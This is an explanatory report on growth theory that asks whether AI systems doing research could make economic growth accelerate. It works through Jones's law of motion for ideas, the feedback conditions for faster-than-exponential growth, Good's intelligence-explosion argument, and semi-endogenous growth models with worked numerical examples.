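# Whether AI-driven research can make economic growth accelerate: feedback and scale effects in growth theory

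## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces. Economists who study growth theory, the branch of economics that explains this increase, attribute most of the lasting rise in income per person to new ideas, such as better machines, medicines, software and ways of organising work. A richer economy can pay for more research, which produces more ideas, which make the economy richer still. This feedback loop might only keep growth going at a steady rate, but if it is strong enough, the growth rate itself rises. AI systems that do research would change the loop by doing work that now requires trained people. The question is whether that change would be enough to make growth accelerate.

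### Levels, growth rates and rising growth rates

Economic growth accelerates in a lasting way only if the growth rate keeps rising. If income per person starts at 100 and grows 2% a year, it reaches 200 after 35 years and 400 after 70. An invention that immediately makes everyone 10% more productive, but leaves the growth rate unchanged, raises those figures to 220 and 440. If the growth rate instead rises permanently to 3%, income is 281 after 35 years and 792 after 70. If the growth rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point every year, income is 356 after 35 years and about 4,050 after 70.

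The cases are easy to confuse in data because inventions take time to spread. If firms need ten years to adopt the 10% invention, growth runs at about 3% for that decade and then drops back to 2%. Someone looking only at that decade could not distinguish this from a permanent rise in growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the light bulb as an example in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. It raised productivity growth while workplaces were installing it, and the boost ended once they all had it. They contrast it with the compound microscope, which made research more efficient and which they credit with a sustained rise in growth. The claim about the microscope depends on the growth theory one assumes. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, one better instrument also raises growth only temporarily, though it leaves productivity at a higher level.

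Education works the same way, according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021). If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive and every researcher gets 20 years of it, researchers are better than untrained workers by a fixed amount that does not keep growing.

Growth paths differ in their doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. In every row of the table, an index of technology starts at 2 and takes ten years to double for the first time.

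| Path | Yearly increase is proportional to | First four doublings (years) | Years to ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subexponential (here linear) | nothing: it is constant | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 10,230 |
| Exponential | the level | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 |
| Double-exponential | the level times its logarithm | 10, 5.8, 4.2, 3.2 | 35 |
| Hyperbolic | the level squared | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | just under 20 |

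On the exponential path, the growth rate is constant. On the double-exponential path, the growth rate rises by a constant percentage a year, but the index is still finite at every date. On the hyperbolic path, the doubling times add up to 20 years, so the equation gives an infinite index in year 20. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) discusses a well-known case from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose digital researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

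Shrinking doubling times therefore show that growth is faster than exponential. They do not show that it is hyperbolic. Ord's example is a quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after; if the pattern goes on, growth gets faster for ever without any date at which it becomes infinite. (The economy above that gains a tenth of a point a year is of this kind.)

Trammell and Korinek point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020) that basic physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. The equation is still useful because an economy might follow the path it describes for a time, until land, energy or something else runs short.

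Writers define "explosive" growth differently. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use the word for any growth faster than exponential, while others use it for GDP growth of 30% a year, whatever the shape of the growth path. In this report it means hyperbolic growth unless the text says otherwise. *Self-sustaining acceleration* is a growth rate that keeps rising while outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stay fixed. Inputs must be held fixed because almost any economy will speed up for a while if its supply of researchers grows faster and faster.

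### Output, inputs and how well one replaces another

Output, *Y*, is everything an economy makes in a year, and productivity is output relative to inputs. The most common measure, labour productivity, is output per hour worked. Technology, *A*, is the stock of useful ideas, which economists measure by how much output a given set of inputs produces. The growth rate of *A* is *g*. Research effort, *R*, combines the people, machines and computing power devoted to finding new ideas.

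A production function is a formula that turns inputs into output. A standard one is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3),

where *K* is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and *L* is labour. The exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another, so here 1% more capital gives about a third of a percent more output. Doubling capital alone raises output by 26%. Doubling capital and labour together doubles it, and economists call this constant returns to scale. If doubling all inputs more than doubles output, returns are increasing.

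The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily one input replaces another. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour, and firms respond by using 2% more machines relative to labour, the elasticity is 2. Trammell and Korinek use left and right shoes as an example of zero elasticity, because extra left shoes are useless however cheap they get. The elasticity is low between food and other goods, and high between factory-made and handmade goods.

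The dividing line is 1, and a numerical example shows why it matters. Suppose one unit of machines and one unit of labour, weighted equally, together make one unit of output. The number of machines then increases 100-fold while labour stays the same.

- With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises from 1 to 1.98, and no number of machines will ever take it past 2.
- With an elasticity of 1, output rises to 10.
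- With an elasticity of 2, it rises to about 30, and machines could produce something with no labour at all.

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the scarce input limits how far output can grow. A *bottleneck* is an input that improves slowly and that more of the other inputs cannot replace. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour in past economies are mostly below 1, which is why adding machines has never been enough to sustain growth by itself. One of the main disputes is whether AI raises the elasticity above 1, and for which kinds of work.

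### Ideas, increasing returns and the size of the economy

Ideas differ from all these inputs because they are *nonrival*, which means that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A machine is rival because while one worker uses it, another cannot. The economist Paul Romer put this distinction at the centre of growth theory in 1990 and received a Nobel Prize for the work in 2018. Charles Jones (2019) gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and a little sugar that saves children with severe diarrhoea. Someone must buy more salts as they run out, but the same recipe can be used to treat any number of children.

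*Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) uses the example of a computer-chip factory to show why this implies increasing returns. A firm can double its output by building a second identical factory and staffing it with equally skilled workers, without having to invent the chip again. Since doubling the rival inputs is enough to double output, doubling the stock of ideas as well must more than double it. In the formula above, doubling capital, labour and technology together quadruples output.

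A copy of the blueprint and an engineer's skill are both rival, though they can look like ideas. Each copy costs something to print, and an engineer who knows the design can work in only one factory at a time. In AI, a better training algorithm is nonrival, while the chips that run it are rival.

Each worker needs a machine to gain from it, so income depends on capital *per person*. But all workers can use the same idea, so income depends on the total stock of ideas. An idea that saves each worker $10 a year is worth $10 million a year in an economy of one million workers and $1 billion in an economy of 100 million, and it costs the same to find in both. A larger population gains more from each idea and also contains more people who might have one. Economists call the results *scale effects*, and Jones distinguishes two forms.

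A **weak scale effect** means that a larger economy has a higher level of income per person but not a permanently higher growth rate. A **strong scale effect** means that the growth rate itself is permanently higher. For example, if one of two isolated economies had twice the population of the other, a weak effect might keep its income per person 25% higher in the long run. Under a strong effect, its income per person might grow at 4% a year against 2%, making it seven times as rich per person after a century if both started at the same income. "Economy" here means everyone who shares ideas, which today is most of the world. Singapore, for example, uses inventions from other countries, so comparing small countries with large ones is a poor test of either effect.

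Jones regards the weak form of scale effects as little more than a restatement of increasing returns, so a growth theory based on ideas can hardly avoid it. The historical evidence is heavily against the strong form.

### The steady two percent

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *AI in Research & Development*, estimates that it is now 18 to 20 times its 1870 level, which is consistent with 2% growth compounded over 150 years (a factor of 19.5). In his 2004 chapter, Charles Jones fitted a trend of constant 1.8% annual growth to the data since 1870 and found that only the Great Depression and the recovery after the Second World War clearly stood out from it. A trend fitted only to the years 1870 to 1929 and then extended came very close to incomes at the time he was writing.

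Between 1950 and 1993, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States rose more than eightfold. If growth had risen in proportion, as the simplest strong scale effect implies, a rate of 2% in 1950 would have become 16% by 1993. Any model of growth has to account for both the steady growth and the rise in research effort. One leading explanation, the semi-endogenous view, is that ideas get harder to find, so it takes ever more research to keep growth at the same rate.

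The great inventions of the period did not shift the trend either. In slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) lists electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones. He says these may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI could be the next invention to do so. He also says, in a remark quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), that many of these technologies automated parts of research, for example through better scientific instruments. Partial automation of research is therefore not new, and so far it has not made growth accelerate.

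Growth is not steady over short or very long periods. It swings a good deal from one decade to the next. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, reports that US labour productivity grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half its rate in the boom of 1995 to 2004. A few years of fast growth after the arrival of AI would look much like that boom, which did not last. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in a later paper also titled *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, stress that constant growth is the exception over longer spans. World growth was near zero before the Industrial Revolution and clearly sped up with it. Because the growth rate has risen before, it can rise again, so models should fit the 2% rate without treating it as permanent.

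### Why AI reopens the question

Trammell and Korinek trace the possible break to the fact that capital accumulates with output but labour does not. A country that becomes 10% richer can buy 10% more computers, but it does not get 10% more people from whom to recruit researchers. It can move a larger share of its workers into research, as rich countries have done for decades, but that share cannot exceed 100%. As long as research needs people, their supply limits the feedback from income to ideas. If machines can do the research, the country can spend its extra output directly on more researchers.

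A second feedback loop may run within AI development without any new spending on machines. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes its simplest form. Once AI can fully automate AI research, better algorithms let the same stock of computing power run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Davidson and colleagues model this technological loop together with the economic loop, in which higher output finances more research. They find that growth becomes faster than exponential when the loops' combined strength overcomes the diminishing returns to ideas.

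Economists who take accelerating growth seriously disagree about how much work would have to be automated, and in which parts of the economy. Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to do all production work, including building more machines, would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, but that automating research alone might not. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but expects the tasks machines cannot yet do to limit the gains until nearly all of them are automated.

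Judging between such views takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to write an equation for how research effort turns into technology, because it shows how strong the feedback must be before growth speeds up. The second is to choose how the size of the economy enters that equation. The resulting model has to reproduce both the steady 2% growth of the recent past and the long ages of slower growth before it. Estimating how fast ideas get harder to find should wait until then, because the same figures on researchers and productivity lead to different estimates under different models. Automation is then added to the model task by task. The next step is to look for what could hold back an automated research workforce, such as slow experiments or scarce computing power, and to compare the result with what AI laboratories measure in their own work. The effect on GDP comes last,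 because software can improve very quickly while most of what people buy, from housing to haircuts, does not.

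## Testing whether a feedback makes growth speed up

### The law of motion for ideas

Most work on this question starts from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 and that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. It gives the speed at which research adds to technology:

d*A*/d*t* = *ν* × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the amount of technology that research adds per year. On the right, *ν* (the Greek letter nu) is a constant for the general productivity of research. The exponent λ is the returns to simultaneous effort: if λ is 0.5, then 1% more research effort makes discoveries come 0.5% faster. Economists usually put λ at 1 or below, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The last term is the effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones. Some old ideas are research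 tools and help. But researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first, which leaves the hard ones. Dividing both sides by *A* turns the equation into one for the growth rate:

*g* = *ν* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

If research effort stays fixed, everything depends on the sign of β. Take an economy whose technology grows 2% a year today.

- With β = 1, growth fades. It is down to 1% after 50 years, when technology has doubled, and to 0.5% a century later, when technology has doubled again.
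- With β = 0, growth stays at 2% for ever.
- With β = −0.5, each idea makes the next one easier to find. Growth reaches 4% after 50 years and goes on rising.

Cunningham and colleagues report that estimates of β are well above zero in studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors. A growing stock of ideas therefore does not speed up growth by itself, so any acceleration has to come from research effort.

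### When better technology supplies the researchers

Better technology can raise research effort, for instance by making computers cheaper or by paying for more laboratories. Suppose that *R* is proportional to *A*^σ, so that 1% better technology brings σ% more effective research effort. Putting this into the growth equation gives

*g* = constant × *A*^ε, where ε = λσ − β.

Growth accelerates when ε is positive, stays constant when it is zero and slows when it is negative. Two opposing effects determine ε. When technology improves by 1%, the extra research effort speeds up discovery by λσ%, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which slows growth by β%.

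Ord derives the case that matters most for AI, in which machines do all the research. The research workforce is then computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Making the software 1% more efficient allows the same chips to run 1% more AI researchers, so σ is 1. The condition for acceleration becomes λ > β, or equivalently a return to research *r* above 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, ε is 0.2 and growth accelerates. With λ = 0.6 and β = 1, ε is −0.4 and growth fades, even though machines do all the research.

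Neither the constant *ν* nor the amount of computing power appears in ε, so more productive research or a bigger budget makes growth faster today without changing whether it will accelerate. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion from a different model, which compares how strongly a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the ratio of the first to the second is above one, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that this is happening. A laboratory that keeps tripling its staff and chips can advance very quickly with ε below zero, and one with ε slightly above zero can show what looks like steady growth for years.

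### The date of infinity

Let *g*₀ be today's growth rate, and measure technology so that its level today is 1. When ε is positive, the solution is

*A*(*t*) = (1 − ε*g*₀*t*)^(−1/ε).

The bracket reaches zero at *t* = 1/(ε*g*₀), where the equation gives an infinite level of technology. Each doubling of technology multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε, so the next doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the last, or 71% as long if ε = 0.5. The doubling times form a shrinking geometric series, so their sum is finite.

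With ε = 0.5 and initial growth of 2% a year, technology in the model would reach infinity in 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years. With initial growth of 110% a year, it would take 1/(0.5 × 1.1) ≈ 1.8 years, or about 22 months. Growth of 110% a year, compounded continuously, triples technology every year. Yearly tripling is one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collect for algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, the first main stage of training a language model.

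| Doublings completed | Growth rate (slow case) | Years elapsed | Growth rate (fast case) | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0 | 110% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.8% | 29.3 | 156% | 6.4 |
| 2 | 4% | 50 | 220% | 10.9 |
| 4 | 8% | 75 | 440% | 16.4 |
| 10 | 64% | 96.9 | 3,520% | 21.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 100 | No limit | 21.8 |

Both economies follow the same path, but one moves along it 55 times as fast. The sign of ε determines whether growth accelerates, and the date depends on both the size of ε and the initial growth rate. If ε were only 0.05, the slow economy would need 1,000 years, and each doubling would be 3.4% shorter than the one before. People living through the first few doublings could hardly tell this from steady growth.

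A starting doubling time can mean either the time implied by today's growth rate or the time the first doubling actually takes, and the two are easy to confuse. At a constant 2%, technology would double in 34.7 years, but in the slow case it doubles in 29.3 because growth speeds up along the way. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of this difference in an example with ε = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Growth becomes infinite after 16.7 months if the 4.5 months expresses today's growth rate, or after 19 months if it is the actual length of the first doubling.

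### Why the infinity is not a forecast

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population figures. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, according to Li and colleagues, who noted a month before that date that the world's population was still finite.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects technology to become infinite. He compares the date when the equation makes it infinite with infinities in physics, which show that something a model leaves out must take over before then. The equation may still be right about most of the rise. In the slow case above, technology is already a thousand times its starting level with three years to go. If the equation held until that point, it would be wrong about only the last 3% of the period.

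The equation leaves out delay. An improved algorithm does not help with research until somebody has trained, tested and deployed a system that uses it. Ord calls the time needed to go once round the loop the *generation time*. He proves that technology can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Solomonoff assumes that computers get faster in a way that meets this condition. Real training runs and chip factories probably have some minimum time that ingenuity cannot remove.

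Li and colleagues find the same when they add a fixed delay to the law of motion. Technology no longer reaches infinity in finite time, however strong the feedback is, but growth still accelerates. With a three-month delay and a return to research of 1.39, the logarithm of technology (roughly, the number of digits in the index) doubles every 6.4 months. Growth can therefore be very fast even when the infinity is ruled out.

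Some infinities are also harmless products of the way people measure. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs between failures, which goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100%.

### Innovations that change the growth rate itself

In the model so far, each idea adds a little to technology, and the growth rate changes only as those additions accumulate. Some ideas seem to affect the growth rate more directly. Paul Romer called them *meta-ideas*, meaning ideas that help people produce and spread other ideas. NYU Stern's *Prof. Paul Romer is highlighted for first proposing the concept of meta-ideas* (2012) gives the patent system, public libraries and universal education as examples.

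In *Economic Growth*, Romer illustrates compound growth with the legend of the chessboard. A penny that doubles on each white square grows to $21.5 million, and one that doubles on every square grows to $92 million billion. Doubling an economy's growth rate has the same effect as adding the black squares.

An illustrative model shows what would happen if such innovations kept coming. Suppose that one arrives after every *N* doublings of technology and multiplies the growth rate by *m*, and that growth is constant in between. If technology now doubles every *D* years, the first innovation arrives after *ND* years, the second takes *ND*/*m* years more, the third *ND*/*m*², and so on. The total is

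*ND* × (1 + 1/*m* + 1/*m*² + …) = *ND* × *m*/(*m* − 1),

which is finite whenever *m* is above 1. Suppose growth starts at 2% a year and doubles after every two doublings of technology. The stages then last 69.3 years, 34.7 years, 17.3 years and so on, and the infinity comes after 139 years. The growth rate rises with technology exactly as it does with ε = 0.5, but in jumps, so the infinity comes 39 years later than in the smooth case. Rare and weak innovations give a finite date too, though it may be too far off to matter. If growth rises by a tenth after every ten doublings, the total is about 3,800 years.

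The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that every innovation *multiplies* the growth rate. If each one instead added two percentage points, so that growth ran at 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, the second, third and fourth stages would last 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 as long as the first. The total length of the stages would increase without limit as more were added, so growth would accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date.

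The second assumption, that growth holds steady between innovations, is harder to defend. With fixed research effort and a positive β, growth falls by a factor of 2^(βN) over the N doublings before the next innovation. If β is 1 and N is 2, growth falls to a quarter of its starting rate, and an innovation that doubles it only brings it back to half. The innovation would have to raise growth more than fourfold for each stage to be faster than the one before. Mass education spread through the United States during the 150 years in which growth held at about 2%, as one would expect if meta-ideas have so far done little more than offset the rising difficulty of research.

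### Good's argument and the reply to it

The best-known argument that machines would set off such a process is older than these growth models. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". His conclusion relies on each new machine designing the next.

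The first step follows from the definition, but it does not imply the conclusion. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better successor, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why gains might shrink like this: ideas may get harder to find, or the loop may run into a bottleneck. In the test above, Good's premise means that σ is at least 1, because machines do all the research, but ε can still be negative if β is large enough.

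Good's argument is still partly a valid objection to the equation in its usual form. When *A* measures the efficiency of software, better technology means more copies of the same researcher, or faster ones. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour and leaves out any gain in intelligence, so it may understate what such machines could do. A more intelligent machine might find ideas that no number of copies of its predecessor would find, which amounts to σ above 1. Cunningham and colleagues concede that the returns to intelligence are poorly understood. The remaining disagreement is about the sizes of σ, λ and β, which a definition cannot settle.

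### Adding up several loops

Technology usually affects research through more than one channel, and Cunningham and colleagues give a general rule for combining them. They multiply the elasticities along each causal chain from the level of technology back to the pace of discovery, then add the results and compare the total with one. Growth fades if the total is below one, is exponential if it equals one, and accelerates if it is above one.

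The threshold is one because a stock that is 1% larger needs 1% more additions each year to keep growing at the same percentage rate.

Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose β is 0.7. The direct effect of existing ideas on discovery then has an elasticity of 1 − β = 0.3. A second chain runs through AI:

- a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 0.8% more capable;
- a 1% rise in capability adds 0.9% to effective research effort;
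- a 1% rise in research effort speeds up discovery by 0.6%.

The product is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.43, and the two chains add up to 0.73, which is below one, so growth fades. If AI systems contributed twice as much to research, the middle figure would rise to 1.8 and the total to 1.16, and growth would accelerate. The total minus one is ε, so this is the earlier test with σ broken down into quantities a laboratory could try to measure.

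In the first version of the example, AI feeds back into AI research, yet growth slows down. Feedback alone therefore doesn't show that growth will accelerate, though people often assume it does. Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably have feedback effects of some kind. To tell whether a feedback loop will make growth accelerate, researchers have to quantify it.

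The simple sum works when only one stock accumulates. If chips and data accumulate as well, the feedback loops interact, and Davidson and colleagues replace the sum with a single number calculated from the whole table of elasticities.

The result of a test can also depend on whether it covers one laboratory or several. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can be self-amplifying when none of its members is. Suppose two rival laboratories learn from each other and, relative to the rising difficulty of research, a gain of one unit at either leads to a further 0.7 units there and 0.4 units at the other. Each laboratory's own loop would die out, but across the two, each unit gained leads to a further 1.1 units, so a test of one laboratory on its own would miss the self-amplification.

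### What random timing changes

The law of motion treats progress as smooth, but real discoveries arrive unpredictably. Li and colleagues build a version in which improvements come at random times, at an average rate that rises with *A*^ε, and each one multiplies technology by some factor. The threshold stays the same, so technology reaches infinity with certainty if the return to research is above 1 and never does if it is 1 or below.

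The date, however, becomes a range of possible dates, and the width of that range depends on the size of the individual improvements. The figures below use ε = 0.39 and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Average months to infinity | Range covering 90% of cases (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 |
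| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 |

Chance hardly matters if progress comes from many small gains, but if it comes from a few breakthroughs, the same exponents are consistent with a wait of seven months or of nearly five years. The forecast also doesn't get more precise relative to the time remaining as the date approaches. With doubling-sized improvements, the standard deviation of the remaining time is 37% of its average, whatever has happened so far.

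Not knowing the exponents adds more uncertainty than chance does. Li and colleagues convert a published range for the return to research, 0.73 to 2.09, into probabilities. If the true value is above 1, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years. The average wait is infinite because ε could be barely above zero. A single date quoted from such a model omits most of this uncertainty.

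Random arrival of improvements also makes acceleration harder to detect. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement and knows both the initial rate and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. To tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error, this observer needs to see 130 improvements of 1% each, which takes about 6.6 months and leaves ten months. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs nine, and by then less than two months remain on average. Actual observers would do worse because they see only published models and benchmark scores.

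### Temporary spurts and changing exponents

All the formulas above hold the exponents constant, but there are good reasons to expect the exponents to change. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways an acceleration can turn out to be a temporary *growth spurt*.

In the first, AI improves only part of what is needed. Suppose training a model takes two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI research improves only the second. When the second becomes ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold gain brings it to 50.5. Overall efficiency can never more than double. At the start, a 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, but after the first tenfold gain it raises it by only 0.09%. A loop that runs through this process may add up to more than one at first and soon fall well below it. Cunningham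 and colleagues suspect that AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new model architectures, where checking takes many.

The second cause is a low ceiling on improvement. If the code that runs basic operations on a chip already reaches 50% of what the hardware allows, it can improve by at most a factor of two.

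Ord sketches how a whole episode might go. Growth starts at the steady pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth settles at a much higher but constant rate, until technology nears some limit and levels off. Growth accelerates only in the middle phase, and someone who measured ε during that phase would get a positive number.

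The world economy's doubling time shrank over a long period, then stopped shrinking. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, uses rough estimates by the economist Brad DeLong for the world economy since the year 0. Successive doublings took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. On average, each took 55% as long as the one before. Someone who extended that pattern in 1975 would have predicted infinite output in about 1993, but the next doubling took 20 years. Christiano still thinks it more likely than not that acceleration will eventually resume, while a reader replied that the highest growth rates may already be in the past. The doubling times alone are not enough to tell which view is right, because they do not show whether the exponents behind the earlier acceleration still hold.

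A spurt can still matter a great deal. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no lasting acceleration, a decade's progress would happen every year.

A failed test can also mislead, because the exponents can change. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the loops in AI research now add up to less than one but are getting stronger, so growth might fail the test this year and pass it later. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither prove nor rule out an explosion, since that depends on how the exponents behave at levels of technology nobody has reached. An estimate of ε applies to the range in which it was measured. It is more informative alongside the direction in which the exponents have been moving and an estimate of how far the generation time can still fall.

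## Choosing how size enters: from Romer's model to semi-endogenous growth

Whether growth accelerates depends on β, and the first modern growth models based on ideas set β to zero. Paul Romer published one in 1990. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published another soon after, as did Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman.

### The first generation

In Romer's model, firms do research because a patent lets them charge more for a new product than it costs to make. The patent stops rivals from selling the product, but they can still read the design and learn from it, so every design makes later researchers more productive. Romer assumed that a researcher with twice as many designs to learn from produces twice as many new ones. Each researcher then adds the same percentage to the stock of designs however large it gets, which means that β is zero. With λ equal to 1, the growth equation shrinks to

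*g* = *ν* × *R*.

Aghion and Howitt, like Grossman and Helpman, treated ideas as better versions of existing products, each a rung on a ladder. If each rung is a 10% improvement and researchers climb one every five years, technology grows about 1.9% a year. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of climbing, and higher rungs are no harder to reach than lower ones, so growth is again proportional to research effort.

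This is the strong scale effect in its simplest form. A country that raises the share of its workers in research from 1% to 1.5% permanently raises its growth rate from 2% to 3%. Two isolated economies of equal size, each growing at 2%, would grow at 4% once they shared their ideas and stopped duplicating each other's work. If population grows 1% a year, the growth rate of income doubles every 70 years.

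If β = 0, then ε = λσ, which is positive whenever better technology increases research effort even slightly. Assuming β = 0 therefore means assuming that even weak feedback from AI makes growth accelerate. Romer chose this assumption largely because it made the model easy to solve. He saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out, and left the question to be settled by evidence.

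### Jones's test

The evidence came five years later, in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995). Jones started from the premise that if a theory makes long-run growth depend on some quantity, and growth has been steady, then either that quantity has also been steady or something else has offset its changes.

The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, and in Japan from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. But growth in US income per person did not speed up. It was 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75% from 1929 to 1987. Jones also looked at total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined and the usual stand-in for *A*. Its growth rate showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan.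 He called the models' prediction "wildly at odds with empirical evidence".

Growth varies so much from year to year that these averages are imprecise. When Jones compared 1880–1929 with 1950–1987, he could not rule out a rise in growth of up to 1.88 percentage points. The models predict a much larger rise, since a fivefold increase in researchers should have added about eight points to a growth rate of 2%. Allowing for countries using each other's ideas does not remove this conflict, because research effort rose in all four countries he studied and therefore in the four combined.

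He applied the same test to an older family of models, in which growth comes from investment in capital and a higher investment rate raises growth permanently. He found that in rich countries a permanent rise in the investment rate lifted growth for at most eight to ten years. A rise of one percentage point eventually left output per person about 1% higher.

The remaining possibility is that something offset the growing number of researchers. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell lists two candidates besides the difficulty of finding ideas. The economists Elias Dinopoulos and Constantinos Syropoulos suggested in 2007 that a larger economy also has more rent-seeking, meaning effort that goes into capturing income instead of creating it. The entrepreneur Patrick Collison has blamed red tape and changes in research culture. To hold growth steady while the number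 of researchers rises fivefold, either would have to cut each researcher's contribution to growth by 80%, and keep cutting it as more people join. Trammell guesses that the rising difficulty of finding ideas explains most, but not all, of the fall in progress per researcher.

The distinction matters for forecasts about AI. If red tape were the whole explanation, β could still be zero, and automated researchers who escaped the red tape would raise growth permanently. If ideas get harder to find, automated researchers face the same difficulty as human ones.

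### The repair: β above zero

In a companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones kept most of Romer's model, including firms that do research for profit. He changed how old ideas affect new ones by letting β be greater than zero.

This still allows old ideas to help. If β lies between 0 and 1, a larger stock of ideas lets the same researchers add more to it each year, but less than in proportion, so the percentage gain shrinks. At β = 1 they add the same absolute amount every year. Above 1, even the absolute amount falls. (In Jones's other notation, these cases are φ between 0 and 1, φ equal to 0, and φ below 0.)

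The long-run growth rate follows from the growth equation in a few lines. On a balanced growth path, where every quantity grows at a constant rate, *g* is constant, so *R*^λ × *A*^(−β) must be constant too. If research effort grows at rate *n*, the term *R*^λ grows at λ*n*. The term *A*^(−β) shrinks at β*g*. The two cancel only if λ*n* = β*g*, so

*g* = λ*n*/β.

With λ = 1, β = 3 and research effort growing 3% a year, technology grows 1% a year in the long run. If it grows faster than that, the difficulty of finding new ideas increases faster than research effort, so growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the reverse happens and growth rises. Growth therefore returns to 1% a year after a disturbance.

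The formula contains neither the constant *ν* nor the share of people who do research. A subsidy that moves more workers into laboratories makes research effort grow faster while they are moving. Once the share settles, research effort again grows only as fast as the population, and *g* returns to its old value. The level of technology stays higher than it would have been, because *A* is proportional to *R*^(λ/β) on the balanced path. This lasting effect on the level of technology, but not on its growth rate, is the weak scale effect. With λ = 1 and β = 3, doubling the share of researchers raises the level of technology by 26%, since 2^(1/3) = 1.26.

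Economists call the result semi-endogenous growth. Research by profit-seeking firms produces the growth, but a factor outside the economics of research sets its long-run rate. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) observe that in practice this factor has to be population, since it is hard to think of another input that can keep growing but that people cannot manufacture. AI systems that do research would be an exception.

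### A tenfold rise in research effort

The two models give very different answers to a simple question: what happens if research effort rises tenfold, once?

Suppose technology in two economies grows 1% a year at first, roughly the US average over the past half-century, and λ is 1 in both. In the Romer economy, β is 0 and research effort is constant. In the semi-endogenous economy, β is 3.1, close to the value of about 3 that Jones gives for the United States as a whole, and research effort grows 3.1% a year, as the formula requires. Then AI systems join the human researchers in both economies, and research effort immediately rises tenfold. After that, it grows at its old rate.

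In the table, "gain" means the level of technology divided by the level it would have reached without the rise.

| Years after the rise | Growth, β = 0 | Gain, β = 0 | Growth, β = 3.1 | Gain, β = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.09 | 7.8% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 10% | 1.6 | 4.4% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.5 | 2.9% | 1.5 |
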